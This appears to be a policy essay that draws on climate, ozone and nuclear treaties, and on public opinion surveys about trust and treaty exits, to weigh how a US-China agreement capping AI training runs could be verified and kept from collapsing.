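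The drawback is that countries gain little from each other when they promise only what they would have done anyway. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made this point in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996), which argued that states often comply with treaties because the treaties ask little of them.

### From Kyoto to Paris

On 25 July 1997, less than five months before governments were due to finish a climate treaty in Kyoto, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution on what it would accept (Voteview, *105th Congress > Senate > Vote 205*). In *S. Res. 98* (1997), senators opposed any treaty that set new emission limits for rich countries without also setting "new specific scheduled commitments" over the same period for developing countries, including China, India and South Korea. They also opposed any treaty that would seriously harm the American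 economy. The resolution was non-binding, as the Republican politician Jack Kemp noted in an article reprinted in the Congressional Record (1997), but it left such a treaty almost no chance of ratification.

The senators objected that China would not have to make any promises, rather than accusing it of breaking promises. The vote is therefore better evidence of concern about how countries share a burden than of distrust of foreign governments, so it only partly supports the claim that distrust made binding climate rules impossible.

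The Kyoto Protocol, adopted that December, did not meet the Senate's condition. It required industrialised countries to cut their emissions between 2008 and 2012 by an average of about 5% from 1990 levels, with a 7% cut for the United States, but set no targets for developing countries. Bill Clinton's administration signed it in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate, and George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

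Kyoto was strict on paper. Experts reviewed each rich country's emissions figures, and a country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus a 30% penalty. But no country had to accept a target for the next period. Canada, whose emissions were far above its limit, announced in 2011 that it would withdraw. Japan and Russia remained members but took on no new targets. China had overtaken the United States as the largest emitter in about 2006, so a treaty that limited neither country's emissions could do little about warming.

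Barack Obama and Xi Jinping tried a different approach in a joint announcement in Beijing on 12 November 2014. Obama said the United States intended to cut its emissions by 26 to 28% from 2005 levels by 2025. Xi said China intended its carbon dioxide emissions to peak around 2030, and to get about 20% of its energy from sources other than fossil fuels by then. Neither promise was legally binding, but each president could tell people at home that the other country was acting too. Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader in the Senate, complained that China would not have to do anything for 16 years.

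Nearly 200 countries adopted the Paris Agreement a year later. All of them have to set targets, which meets much of the Senate's 1997 objection, but none has a legal duty to reach its target. The final draft stated that rich countries "shall" set targets covering their whole economies, but the Americans insisted on "should" because a binding duty could have required the Senate's approval. Obama was then able to join by executive agreement in September 2016, on the same day as China.

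### How reporting works under the Paris Agreement

The agreement relies on a cycle of targets, reports and reviews:

1. Every five years, each country submits a new target. It should be more ambitious than the last one, but the country decides what form the target takes and how hard it will be to reach.
2. Every two years, each government reports its emissions, which it calculates with methods from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's scientific body on the subject. It also reports progress towards its target, using indicators it has chosen itself. Developing countries can use simpler methods if they lack the capacity, and the poorest countries and small islands can report when they are able to. The first reports were due at the end of 2024.
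3. A team of experts, most of them nominated by other governments, looks for errors and gaps in the report and suggests improvements. The team may not judge whether the target is ambitious enough.
4. Other governments put questions to the country, first in writing and then in a meeting.
5. Every five years, governments take stock of their collective progress and compare it with the agreement's goal of keeping warming well below 2°C. They do not grade individual countries. The first stocktake ended in 2023.

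If a country fails to submit a target or a required report, the Paris Agreement's compliance committee can do little more than contact it, offer help and publish a finding of fact. The agreement requires the committee to be "non-punitive", so it can't impose fines or sanctions. It also can't open a case over a country's failure to meet its target. About 95% of countries missed the February 2025 deadline for submitting new targets, and none faced a penalty. A country can also leave the agreement, as the United States has done.

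Reporting under the Paris Agreement therefore allows a good deal of verification but almost no enforcement. A government that misses its target has still met its main legal duties if it publishes honest figures. In 2024, for example, American emissions were roughly 20% below 2005 levels, well short of the target Obama had set for 2025.

It is hard to tell how much difference the Paris Agreement has made. In 2025 the UN Environment Programme estimated that current policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming this century, compared with forecasts of well over 3°C before the agreement. Some of that improvement came from cheaper solar panels and batteries, which countries would have bought anyway. In *Catalytic Cooperation* (2020), the political scientist Thomas Hale argues that early voluntary action can lower costs and build support for further action. If he is right, the agreement may have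 helped make the panels cheaper too.

### Which agreements voters prefer

*Public Support for Global Climate Cooperation* (Bechtel and Scheve 2012) tested which features of a climate agreement win public support. In the summer of 2012, 8,500 people in France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States each compared four pairs of invented agreements and chose the one they preferred in each pair. The agreements varied at random in their cost, who paid, how many countries joined, those countries' share of emissions, who monitored compliance and how large the sanctions were. The table shows how some of these changes affected the chance that a respondent would choose an agreement.

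| Change in the agreement | Effect on support, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Cost to households rises from 0.5% to 1% of GDP | −10 |
| Cost to households rises from 0.5% to 2% of GDP | about −25 |
| 80 countries join instead of 20 | +9 |
| 160 countries join instead of 20 | +15 |
| Countries pay in proportion to current emissions, instead of only rich countries paying | +5 to +7 |
| Medium sanctions for missing a target, instead of none | −2 |
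| High sanctions for missing a target, instead of none | −5 |

Cost mattered most. In the United States, 1% of GDP came to $107 a month for an average household. But an agreement gained more support from having 160 member countries instead of 20 than it lost when its cost doubled from 0.5% to 1% of GDP. People also preferred agreements under which developing countries paid something, much as the senators had in 1997.

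These results support wide membership, but not agreements as loose as the Paris Agreement. Respondents preferred monitoring by an independent commission to monitoring by national governments, and small sanctions to none, though the preference for small sanctions was clear only in France and Germany. Voters in these countries seem to want slightly more enforcement than governments have been willing to accept.

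Later work confirms that people like other countries to take part. For *Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism* (2022), Bechtel, Scheve and van Lieshout surveyed 2,000 people in each of France, Germany and the United Kingdom in April 2019. They asked about a carbon tax that the respondent's country could adopt alone or with others. According to ECONtribute, a German research group to which Bechtel belongs, people were more willing to bear the costs of climate policy if other countries contributed.

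An agreement doesn't need to include everyone, though. *Public Acceptance of International Redistribution in High-Income Countries* (Fabre, 2025) surveyed 12,001 people in 11 high-income countries about an international scheme that would make polluters buy permits and share the proceeds equally among people in the member countries. When members, including China and the EU, produced 72% of the world's emissions, 68% of respondents accepted the scheme. When China and several rich countries stayed out and members produced about a third of emissions, 65% still accepted it. Support for a climate agreement does not seem to depend heavily on whether China, the West's main rival, joins.

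Respondents were more sensitive to seeing how the burden was shared. Some of those who read about the larger group also saw a map of what each country would gain or lose, on which China neither gained nor lost. Their support was almost seven points lower. The map also made the cost to their own country more obvious, so the drop can't be attributed entirely to a sense of unfairness.

Support for a costly global scheme can be broad but still vulnerable to a campaign against it. Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch (2025), in *Majority support for global redistributive and climate policies*, found that 54% of Americans and 76% of Europeans supported such a scheme after learning that it would cost the average person in their country money. Support was 11 points lower among Americans who first read six arguments against the scheme and three in favour.

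### Matching and punishing

International relations theorists have often assumed that countries cooperate through reciprocity, limiting themselves only as long as others do. Tingley and Tomz (2013), in *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, examined surveys from 26 countries and found that most people don't think this way about climate. In the United States and 12 European countries, an average of 79% wanted their country, or Europe, to do as much as it could even if others did less. In a World Bank poll of 16 countries, 86% favoured acting whether or not there was a global deal, including 96% in China and 73% in the United States. The World Bank asked respondents whether their country would have a "responsibility" to act, which probably encouraged them to say yes.

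Naming particular countries made little difference. In nine surveys between 2002 and 2013, pollsters asked Americans whether their country should cut emissions regardless of what others did, or only if others did too. On average, about 80% of those with an opinion wanted cuts regardless, and only 9% wanted to wait for both industrial countries and developing ones such as China and India. So few Americans would have insisted on the condition that 95 senators had supported a few years earlier, in 1997. Distrust or resentment of other countries can affect a treaty through politicians and industries even when most voters don't share it.

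Tingley and Tomz also asked 708 Americans, recruited online, how the United States should respond to a country that had promised to cut its use of fossil fuels but had greatly increased it instead. They told half the group that the country had only said it would make the cuts, and the other half that it had signed a treaty. Only 2 or 3% in each group wanted the United States to burn more fossil fuels in response. Punishing the country in other ways was much more popular, especially after a treaty:

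| Response | Country had only said it would cut, % | Country had signed a treaty, % |
|---|---|---|
| Criticise it publicly | 48 | 59 |
| Cut off trade with it | 37 | 51 |
| Do nothing | 19 | 11 |

The sample leaned Democratic, so levels of support would probably differ in the country as a whole. The estimate of the treaty's effect is more reliable, because the researchers assigned people to the two groups at random.

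Both supporters and critics of loose agreements can cite these results. Pledge and review depends on embarrassing governments that fall short, and almost half the respondents wanted to criticise a country that had broken even an informal promise. But a formal treaty increased support for punishment, and governments give up that added support when they rely on joint announcements. The Paris Agreement falls in between because it is a treaty whose targets are not binding. Many voters may not know this, but opponents of sanctions would surely point it out.

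### What people believe about each other

People also tend to underestimate how many others would accept a cost. The largest source of evidence is the Global Climate Change Survey, which covered 129,902 people in 125 countries as part of the Gallup World Poll in 2021 and 2022. Interviewers asked respondents whether they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, and how many out of 100 people in their country they thought would. Weighted by population, 69% said they would give 1%, but the average guess was 43%. The average guess was below the true figure in all 125 countries.

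Some of this gap may arise because people who have no idea guess something close to half. But the average guess was below half, so many people must be pessimistic. Telling an interviewer that you would give up 1% of your income is also easier than doing it. In a separate American sample, people who said yes donated 43% more to a climate charity than those who didn't, which suggests that the answers reflect some willingness to give, though not that everyone who said yes would pay.

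These beliefs could affect cooperation. In the survey, each extra percentage point in a person's guess about others was associated with a 0.46-point increase in the chance that the person would contribute. If that relationship were entirely causal, closing the 26-point gap would raise willingness to contribute by about 12 points. The real effect is probably smaller, because people who care about the climate may also assume others care.

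People misjudge public opinion abroad as well as at home. Fabre found that the median respondent underestimated support for a global climate scheme in their own country by 16 points, and that respondents outside the United States underestimated American support by 22 points. *Beliefs about Climate Beliefs* (Mildenberger and Tingley, 2017) used six surveys of the public, political elites and intellectual elites in the United States and China, and found that people in both countries underestimated how many of their fellow citizens accepted that climate change was happening.

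International action may also make people slightly more supportive of global policies. Fabre told a random half of respondents about agreements and negotiations on global problems, such as a planned levy on shipping emissions. This raised the share who thought large transfers to poor countries were likely by seven points, from 33%, and the share of global policies they supported by one point. The effect on support is tiny, but it goes against the worry that people who hear about modest agreements will decide the problem is being solved.

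### What carries over to AI

The finding about shared burdens probably applies to AI. The climate experiments suggest that Americans would object to a treaty that exempted other countries with large data centres. But a fair share is harder to define for AI than for emissions cuts, which countries can divide by population, wealth or past pollution. If the United States is ahead in AI, the same cap for both countries might seem fair to Americans but seem to the Chinese like a way of keeping them in second place.

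People may also underestimate foreign support for AI rules. No published survey seems to have asked Americans to guess how many people in China want limits on AI, or asked people in China to guess the same about Americans. Americans' guesses might not be too low, because Lundgren and Tallberg found that Chinese respondents preferred national AI rules to international ones. Correcting Americans' beliefs about the Chinese public would also do little to change what they expect from the Chinese government, which is what p measures.

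Researchers could test all this with existing methods. *Building mass support for global pandemic recovery efforts in the United States* took the approach that Bechtel and Scheve had used for climate agreements and applied it to agreements on pandemic recovery. A similar experiment on AI could vary the size of the cap, the member countries, the inspectors and the sanctions.

The evidence on matching applies less well to AI. A country that responds to a rival's pollution by polluting more harms itself, which may explain why so few people want to. Many more people would probably support resuming AI training after a rival cheats, because their country might gain an important technology. Trade sanctions are also a weaker threat in AI, because the United States already restricts exports of advanced chips to China and would have less left to withhold.

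The climate also differs from AI in ways that make loose agreements much safer. Outsiders can estimate most carbon dioxide emissions from records of fuel production and trade, and measure how much has built up in the air. These estimates can be wrong. In 2015 China revised its coal consumption figures for some earlier years up by as much as 17%. But large errors tend to come to light eventually.

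The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phases out gases that damage the ozone layer, is an example. In 2018 scientists reported, based on air samples, that emissions of one of these gases, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although countries had reported no new production since 2010. The next year, other researchers traced about half of the increase to eastern China, and emissions there fell after a Chinese crackdown. Detecting and tracing the emissions did not require permission to enter a factory, but an illegal AI training run leaves no comparable trace in the air.

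Detection took about six years, which was tolerable because the ozone layer recovers over decades. Warming is also gradual, so a government that discovers at the next five-year review that others have fallen behind has lost money and time but can still change its policy. Five-year reviews would be far too slow for AI training runs. Cheating on emissions also saves a country some money but gives it no sudden military lead. If L is a quarter of B for a climate target, any p over 20% makes signing worthwhile. For the earlier AI cap, where L is three times B, p must be over 75%.

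However, AI agreements can cover many things besides a cap, and some of these look more like climate targets. The table gives a rough judgement for four possible promises.

| Promise | What a country loses if only the other side breaks the promise | Chance that outsiders would notice a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Test its own models before release | Little, since testing still makes its own models safer | Low without access to the developer |
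| Report serious AI incidents | Some secrets, and the warnings it expected in return | Low, unless the incident spreads or someone leaks it |
| Keep humans in charge of military decisions | Possibly speed in a war | Very low |
| Cap training runs | Possibly a decisive lead | Depends on inspections |

Pledge and review works well for promises near the top of the table, because a country benefits from keeping them even if its rival breaks its own. It works badly for a cap on training runs, because a government that set its own cap would choose one too high to slow its developers down.

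### A first step or a replacement

Supporters of the US-China incident channel and the Paris Call can point to the ozone agreements. The Vienna Convention of 1985 asked governments to cooperate on research and share information but did not limit any gas. Two years later, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, with binding cuts and restrictions on trade with countries that stayed out. Meetings about AI incidents could likewise prepare for stricter rules, because officials would have to agree on definitions, test methods and points of contact that any later treaty would also need. Starting with limits would probably delay any agreement for years.

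But the ozone talks had advantages that AI talks lack. Scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica shortly after governments adopted the Vienna Convention, and DuPont, the largest American producer of the damaging gases, came to support international limits. Governments had also agreed in Vienna to aim for a binding protocol by 1987. Neither the US-China incident channel nor the Paris Call has such a timetable.

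Modest agreements may also build little trust. Reporting a minor incident is easy for a government, so an honest record of reporting is weak evidence that it would keep to an expensive cap, just as Soviet compliance with the INF Treaty was weak evidence of Soviet conduct on biological weapons. Cooperation on minor matters can also stop when relations worsen. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China suspended its climate talks with the United States along with several military ones. The climate talks resumed that November, but an incident channel would be most useful during such a quarrel.

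Critics think loose agreements can take the place of binding rules. In climate diplomacy, governments moved from voluntary aims in 1992 to binding targets in 1997, then back to voluntary targets in 2015, and have since shown little interest in binding ones. A leader who announces an AI dialogue gets some of the credit for dealing with the problem without limiting any company. Developers that sign voluntary pledges can also argue that laws are unnecessary. The public may be harder to satisfy, if Bechtel and Scheve's respondents are a guide, but few voters will notice whether a dialogue has led to a treaty.

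The two sides disagree partly about what would happen without the loose agreement. Settling for pledges gives up a stronger agreement if a binding treaty is possible within a few years. But if the alternative is nothing, as it would have been for the United States and China on climate in 2014, pledges are an improvement even if they never lead to anything stricter. On AI, no binding treaty between the two countries is close, so the dialogue probably isn't displacing one today. It could still do so later, if a serious incident made both governments willing to accept limits and they offered another round of talks instead. Setting a date now for negotiating limits and inspections, following the Vienna example, could reduce that risk without requiring either government to accept any yet.

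## Fear of cheating and fear that a partner will leave

People who distrust a foreign government may expect it to break an agreement in secret or to leave it openly. Inspections reduce the fear of cheating because inspectors can look for hidden data centres. They do very little to reduce the fear of exit because a government that leaves openly has nothing to hide. At most, inspectors might notice a government preparing to leave, for example by stockpiling chips.

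The earlier calculation of whether a treaty is worth signing assumed that both sides would stay in it. Let V be what the treaty is worth to a voter while it lasts, allowing for the chance of cheating. Let e be the chance that the other side leaves soon after the treaty starts, and x what the voter's country loses if that happens. The voter should support the treaty if

(1 − e)·V > e·x

or equivalently if e < V / (V + x). With the values used earlier, perfect inspection makes the treaty worth 0.70 to a voter who puts the chance of compliance at 75%, and 0.10 to one who puts it at 25%. The table shows the highest chance of exit that each would accept.

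| Loss if the other side leaves (x) | Voter who puts compliance at 75% | Voter who puts compliance at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 78% | 33% |
| 1 | 41% | 9% |
| 3 | 19% | 3% |

More inspectors would not change these figures, which assume that inspectors catch every breach, but the size of x matters a great deal. A partner that leaves openly gives some warning, so the loss may be no bigger than that from a breach caught early, which was 0.2 in the earlier example. The loss is bigger if a country has given up something it can't quickly get back. American developers that had cancelled data centres to comply with a cap might need years to rebuild, while China, if it had stockpiled chips, could start training at once. Chinese officials could fear the same of the United States, whose developers have better chips.

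### Which countries people call reliable

Of Pew's survey questions, the one asking whether the United States is a reliable partner comes closest to measuring fear that a partner will leave. In 2026, 35% of Canadians called the US very or somewhat reliable, down from 83% in 2022, according to Wike and colleagues. Of the 17 countries with earlier figures, the table shows the five where this share fell furthest, followed by the six where a majority still calls the US reliable.

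| Country | 2021 | 2022 | 2026 | Change since 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 62 | 83 | 31 | −52 |
| Canada | 68 | 83 | 35 | −48 |
| Netherlands | 80 | 88 | 41 | −47 |
| Germany | 72 | 83 | 39 | −44 |
| Australia | 63 | 79 | 37 | −42 |
| Israel | – | 83 | 87 | +4 |
| Hungary | – | 59 | 65 | +6 |
| Japan | 76 | 76 | 59 | −17 |
| Poland | – | 85 | 57 | −28 |
| South Korea | 58 | 83 | 57 | −26 |
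| Singapore | 69 | 68 | 51 | −17 |

Several countries in the second group, such as Israel, Japan, Poland and South Korea, depend on American protection against a hostile neighbour. People there may have more reason to hope that the US is reliable, or they may see more evidence that it is, such as American troops and weapons.

The 2022 figures are an unusually high starting point. Pew asked the question shortly after Russia invaded Ukraine, when the US was sending Ukraine weapons, and the Swedish figure had risen by 21 points in a year. Measured from 2021, the fall in Canada is still 33 points.

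In 2021, a few months after Trump's first term, Pew found that about seven in ten Canadians and Germans called the US reliable, even though it had left four major agreements during that term. A change of president can apparently restore much of this trust within months, but the next change can remove it again.

Many respondents were probably not thinking about treaties. Only 17% of Canadians approved of Trump's tariffs and 13% of his handling of Greenland, and either could make the United States seem unreliable.

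Across the 17 middle-income countries that Pew surveyed, Schulman and colleagues report that a median of 69% of people now call China reliable, compared with 49% for the US. The gap is widest in Pakistan, where 84% call China reliable and 36% the US, and also large in South Africa (72% to 46%) and Mexico (58% to 34%). The Philippines is an exception, with 81% calling the US reliable and 42% China, and opinion is about evenly balanced in Argentina, Brazil, Colombia and Peru. In Malaysia, a likely host for inspectors because of its data centres, the share calling the US reliable fell from 43% in 2022 to 19%.

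### Agreements that the United States has left

| Agreement | When the US left | Notice given | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | June 2002 | Six months | Russia renounced START II, a treaty on long-range weapons, the next day |
| Iran nuclear deal | May 2018 | None | Iran began to exceed its limits in 2019 |
| INF Treaty | August 2019 | Six months | The US tested a formerly banned type of missile 16 days later |
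| Paris Agreement | November 2020 | One year | The US rejoined in February 2021 |
| Open Skies Treaty | November 2020 | Six months | Russia left in December 2021 |
| Paris Agreement, second exit | January 2026 | One year | Other members stayed |

George W. Bush ended the ABM Treaty because he wanted to build missile defences that it banned. Trump ordered the other five exits. He left the INF Treaty over a Russian breach, and he accused Russia of violating the Open Skies Treaty, which let more than 30 countries fly unarmed observation planes over each other's territory. In those two cases, alleged cheating by one side gave the other a reason to leave. In the Paris and Iran exits, Trump rejected agreements that a political rival had made.

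The table contains only exits, so it makes leaving look more common than it is. Between 1945 and 2010, governments ratified multilateral treaties 74,255 times and left them unilaterally 572 times. The US also remains in many agreements, including the treaties on chemical and biological weapons. But an AI cap would probably be unpopular with part of one American party from the start, as the Iran deal and the Paris Agreement were. The record of those two agreements is therefore more relevant than that of the average treaty.

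### The Iran nuclear deal

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from economic sanctions. For 15 years it would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, far below the roughly 90% needed for weapons, and keep no more than 300 kilograms of it. Inspectors could monitor its enrichment plants continuously, its production of centrifuges for 20 years and its uranium mills for 25. If Iran refused them access to a suspicious site, the parties had to settle the dispute within 24 days. Any of the other parties could bring back UN sanctions over a serious breach without facing a veto.

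Americans doubted from the start that Iran would keep its promises. Pew Research Center's *Iran Nuclear Agreement Meets With Public Skepticism* describes a poll taken in the week after the agreement. Among people who had heard of the agreement, 26% were confident that Iran's leaders would abide by its terms, but 45% were confident that the US and international agencies could monitor Iran's compliance. The difference was largest among the agreement's supporters, with 75% trusting the monitoring and 50% trusting Iran's leaders.

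Only 33% of all adults in that poll approved of the deal, while 45% disapproved. A Washington Post and ABC News survey at about the same time found 56% in favour and 37% against. Its question described inspections of Iran's facilities and the return of sanctions if Iran cheated, whereas Pew's described none of the terms. Some of the difference arose because fewer people in the second survey had no opinion, and its question also mentioned the deal's benefits. Still, the two polls suggest that inspections and penalties can win over people who expect cheating.

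Inspectors from the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, then found that Iran was keeping to the deal. In 2016 Iran twice went slightly over its limit for heavy water, which some reactors use, and then sent the excess abroad. According to the IAEA, its director general, Yukiya Amano, told its board in March 2018 that inspectors had been able to visit every site they needed to. Trump announced the American withdrawal on 8 May. The next day Amano (2018), in *Statement by IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano Following President Trump's Announcement*, confirmed that Iran was implementing its commitments and said it was subject to "the world's most robust nuclear verification regime".

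Better inspections would probably not have kept Trump in the deal. He accused Iran of lying about its past weapons work, but he also had objections that inspections could not have resolved, namely that the limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups.

American voters did not force Trump to leave the Iran nuclear deal. Just before the withdrawal, CNN (2018) reported that 62% of Americans believed Iran had violated the agreement, but only 29% wanted to leave it. At least 33% must therefore have believed Iran was cheating without wanting to withdraw. Among Republicans, 51% wanted to leave. Public opinion was also shallow. In a Pew Research Center survey from around the same time, only 27% of Americans had heard a lot about the deal, and 28% had no opinion of it.

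Fear that the US would leave the Iran nuclear deal was more common among Iranians than support for leaving was among Americans. In an April 2018 survey reported in the Iran Primer's *Poll*, almost no Iranians expected the US to keep its side of the deal, though most expected the other powers to do so. About two-thirds wanted Iran to retaliate if the US left. Iranian support for the deal fell from 76% in August 2015 to 51% in December 2018, according to Good Authority, a website where political scientists write about current affairs. By then 72% agreed that the experience had shown concessions were not worthwhile, because Iran could not rely on other powers to honour an agreement. The American exit does not explain all of the decline, because the deal also brought fewer economic benefits than Iranians had hoped for. People in Iran may also hide their views from pollsters, as they may in China.

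Iran stayed within its limits for about a year after the American withdrawal. It then exceeded them in stages, and by 2021 it was enriching some uranium to 60% and admitting inspectors to fewer places. Joe Biden tried to revive the deal. Smeltz, Farmanesh and Helm found in *Iranians and Americans Support A Mutual Return to JCPOA* that sizeable shares of both publics still supported the deal in 2021. But each government wanted the other to act first, and Iran also wanted a guarantee, which Biden could not give, that no later president would leave again.

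On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board declared that Iran was breaching its basic safeguards obligations, which require a country to account for its nuclear material. That day Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that morning, as Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) recounts. The US later joined the attack. In September Britain, France and Germany restored UN sanctions through a procedure in the 2015 nuclear deal.

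The 2026 war damaged more nuclear facilities, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) describes the 14-point memorandum on ending the war that the US and Iran signed in June. The two governments soon disagreed about what it required. AP's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026) reports that the head of the UN nuclear agency expects inspections to go ahead, while Iran says they can happen only after a final deal.

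Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*, reports that Iran still had not let inspectors return to the bombed sites by 19 November. In the previous quarter, inspectors had visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr, and nobody outside the country could account for Iran's highly enriched uranium. The IAEA does not know exactly where the Isfahan plant is.

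The American withdrawal did not make war inevitable. Iran chose to enrich uranium far beyond the needs of its power plants, and Israel had opposed the deal from the beginning. The agency's 2025 finding also gave some support to people who had always suspected Iran of hiding things. But the inspections worked as intended while the deal lasted, though they could not keep the US in it. After the US left, Iran had less reason to admit inspectors, so the withdrawal also weakened the checks on cheating.

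The case also gives other governments a reason to fear inspections, because Israel and the US bombed plants that Iran had declared. If an AI agreement required China to give the location of every large data centre, a Chinese official might worry that other countries would use the list to choose targets.

### Russian and Chinese conduct

Russia has both broken agreements and left them. Besides violating the INF Treaty, it seized Crimea in 2014 despite its 1994 promise to respect Ukraine's borders, made when Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory. In 2007 Russia suspended its participation in a treaty limiting tanks and other conventional forces in Europe, and in 2023 it formally left. It also withdrew its ratification of the nuclear test ban treaty that year, pointing out that the US had never ratified it.

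A government that suspends a treaty can be harder to deal with than one that openly leaves. Russia stopped admitting American inspectors to its nuclear bases in August 2022, about six months before it suspended New START. It said it would still respect the limits on warheads, but the US could no longer check in person. A Chinese or American government could do the same under an AI treaty, claiming to respect the treaty's limits while turning inspectors away.

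China has not left any major arms control treaty, though it has accepted few limits on its own weapons. Other governments more often accuse it of staying in agreements but not complying with them. The US has long argued that China subsidises industries in breach of World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, and China fell well short of its promised purchases of American goods in 2020 and 2021. Britain accused it of breaking the 1984 agreement on Hong Kong's freedoms. China has complied after losing some trade cases. In 2014, for example, the WTO ruled against its limits on exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, and China dropped its quotas the next year.

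The US has a mixed record in the same organisation. When a panel ruled in 2020 that Trump's tariffs on China broke its rules, the US appealed to a court that could not hear the case because the US had blocked the appointment of judges.

A truce in 2025 is a closer parallel to an AI deal. In May the US and China agreed in Geneva to cut their tariffs for 90 days. Within about three weeks Trump accused China of violating the agreement, and American officials complained about delayed exports of rare earths. China replied that the US had violated it with new restrictions on AI chips, including a warning against using those made by Huawei. The truce had no neutral body to decide who was right. People in either country who heard only their own government's account could reasonably have concluded that the other side cheats.

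### Does leaving a treaty damage trust?

Leaving a treaty might reduce other countries' trust, or it might only reflect a change of government that would have reduced cooperation anyway. In *Damaged Relations*, Schmidt (2023) tried to separate these explanations using 222 cases between 1945 and 2010 in which a country was the first to leave a multilateral treaty. He compared how often the remaining members later ratified other treaties that the leaving country had already joined with how often similar countries that had never belonged to the original treaty did so.

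Members ratified 7.9% fewer such treaties over the seven years from the exit, compared with non-members. That is about 29 fewer ratifications out of 368 for a typical treaty with 25 members. If a new leader's hostility to cooperation explained the whole effect, non-members should have reacted too, and cooperation would often have declined before the exit. Schmidt found that non-members did not change their behaviour and that cooperation did not decline before the exit.

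Domestic change still matters. After an exit, the departing countries joined fewer treaties with both members and non-members. Both explanations are probably partly right, with changes at home leading to exits, which then harm relations with the remaining members. In other work, Schmidt concludes that withdrawals slow the creation of international law overall.

If this pattern holds for China, the American exits from the Iran deal and the Paris Agreement should have hurt relations with it more than the exits from the ABM, INF and Open Skies treaties, which China never joined. But Schmidt's data end before Trump's first exit and leave out bilateral treaties. They also cover government actions rather than public opinion. He found bigger effects when an exit attracted more public attention, and exits from economic and security treaties also reduced cooperation on other subjects. An AI cap would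 probably be an economic or security treaty, and leaving it would probably attract public attention.

Foreign publics may lose trust in the US even if it doesn't leave an agreement. *Divisions at Home, Broken Promises Abroad* (Webley-Brown and Sukin, 2025) reports a survey experiment in several countries on how American politics affects confidence in American nuclear promises. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *New cross-national survey data*, the experiment's main finding is that polarisation among the American public reduces trust whichever party controls the White House or Congress. If so, a Democratic victory would restore less trust than the rebound in Pew's 2021 figures suggests, because foreigners would expect the Republicans to return.

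### Making an exit rarer or less harmful

Negotiators have several ways to reduce the chance of an exit, e, or the loss it causes, x.

A treaty that requires six months' notice of withdrawal gives the other side time to prepare. For an AI cap, this would help only if the cap and the inspections stayed in force during the notice period. The leaving country could still legally buy chips and collect data, much as the US had a missile ready to test soon after the INF Treaty ended. A country that caught its partner cheating would also need the right to resume training at once. A notice clause takes little time to negotiate, but a long notice period might put governments off signing. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences* (Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger, 2020) notes that theorists see the design of exit clauses as one influence on whether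 countries take part. Six months to a year seems the most that either government would accept, given how quickly AI changes.

A Senate vote to join a treaty does not stop a president from leaving it, as the US withdrawals from the ABM and INF treaties showed. The US Constitution does not mention leaving treaties, and in 1979 the Supreme Court declined to decide whether Jimmy Carter could end a defence treaty with Taiwan on his own. Congress required 120 days' warning before any notice of withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, but the Trump administration called the requirement unconstitutional and ignored it. In 2023 Congress barred presidents from leaving NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, and no president has tested the restriction.

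Because an AI cap would bind private companies, an ordinary law might do more than a condition on the treaty. If Congress wrote the cap into domestic law, it would still apply to American developers after a president left the treaty, until Congress repealed it. A president could decline to enforce the law, but developers who broke it would risk penalties under the next president. Passing the law would add months or years to the process, and a similar law in China would not constrain China's leaders, who control their own legislature. American senators might also worry that their developers would remain under a cap that China no longer observed, unless the law made the cap depend on Chinese compliance.

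The two countries could carry out the treaty in stages, so that a country whose partner left early would have given up little. They could exchange lists of large data centres, then admit inspectors to one site each, then adopt a high cap and lower it over time. If a partner's exit from the full treaty would cause a loss of 3, ten equal stages would put only 0.3 at risk at a time.

Dividing a treaty into stages does not by itself make a wary voter more willing to take each one, because the gain from each stage shrinks along with the possible loss. In the formula, the tolerable chance of exit stays the same when V and x shrink by the same proportion. Stages help if people learn from the earlier ones, or if the later ones are valuable enough to keep a partner in. The two sides' steps also need to be similarly easy to reverse. Iran sent most of its enriched uranium abroad and removed about two-thirds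 of its installed centrifuges before the other side lifted sanctions in January 2016, but Trump restored the American sanctions within six months of leaving the nuclear deal. An American promise to relax chip export controls would also be easy to reverse, while chips already delivered would be hard to take back.

An agreement phased in over ten three-month stages would take two and a half years to reach full effect, during which developers could train several generations of models under a cap too high to constrain them. Fewer, larger stages would be quicker but riskier.

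Having more parties can help an agreement survive one member's exit, but does not guarantee it. The Paris Agreement has survived two American exits because its other members stayed. The Iran deal had seven parties but did not survive the American exit, largely because European companies feared American sanctions if they kept trading with Iran. *After Exit* (Heinkelmann-Wild, 2021) argues that an institution's survival after an American withdrawal depends on whether other leaders can take over and how much authority the institution has. Von Borzyskowski's analysis of 532 international organisations found that withdrawals in general do not cause them to dissolve, though the exit of a founding member can hasten their end.

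The US and China would both be founders of an AI treaty, and no other country has enough chips to replace either. Other members could still make leaving more damaging. If the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan agreed to stop supplying chips and chipmaking machines to any country that left, leaving would badly hurt China and would hurt even the US. But those governments rely on the US for their defence, and China would doubt that they would ever punish it. Taiwan's membership would also be a serious obstacle. Talks among more countries are slow too, and the negotiations that produced the Paris Agreement took four years.

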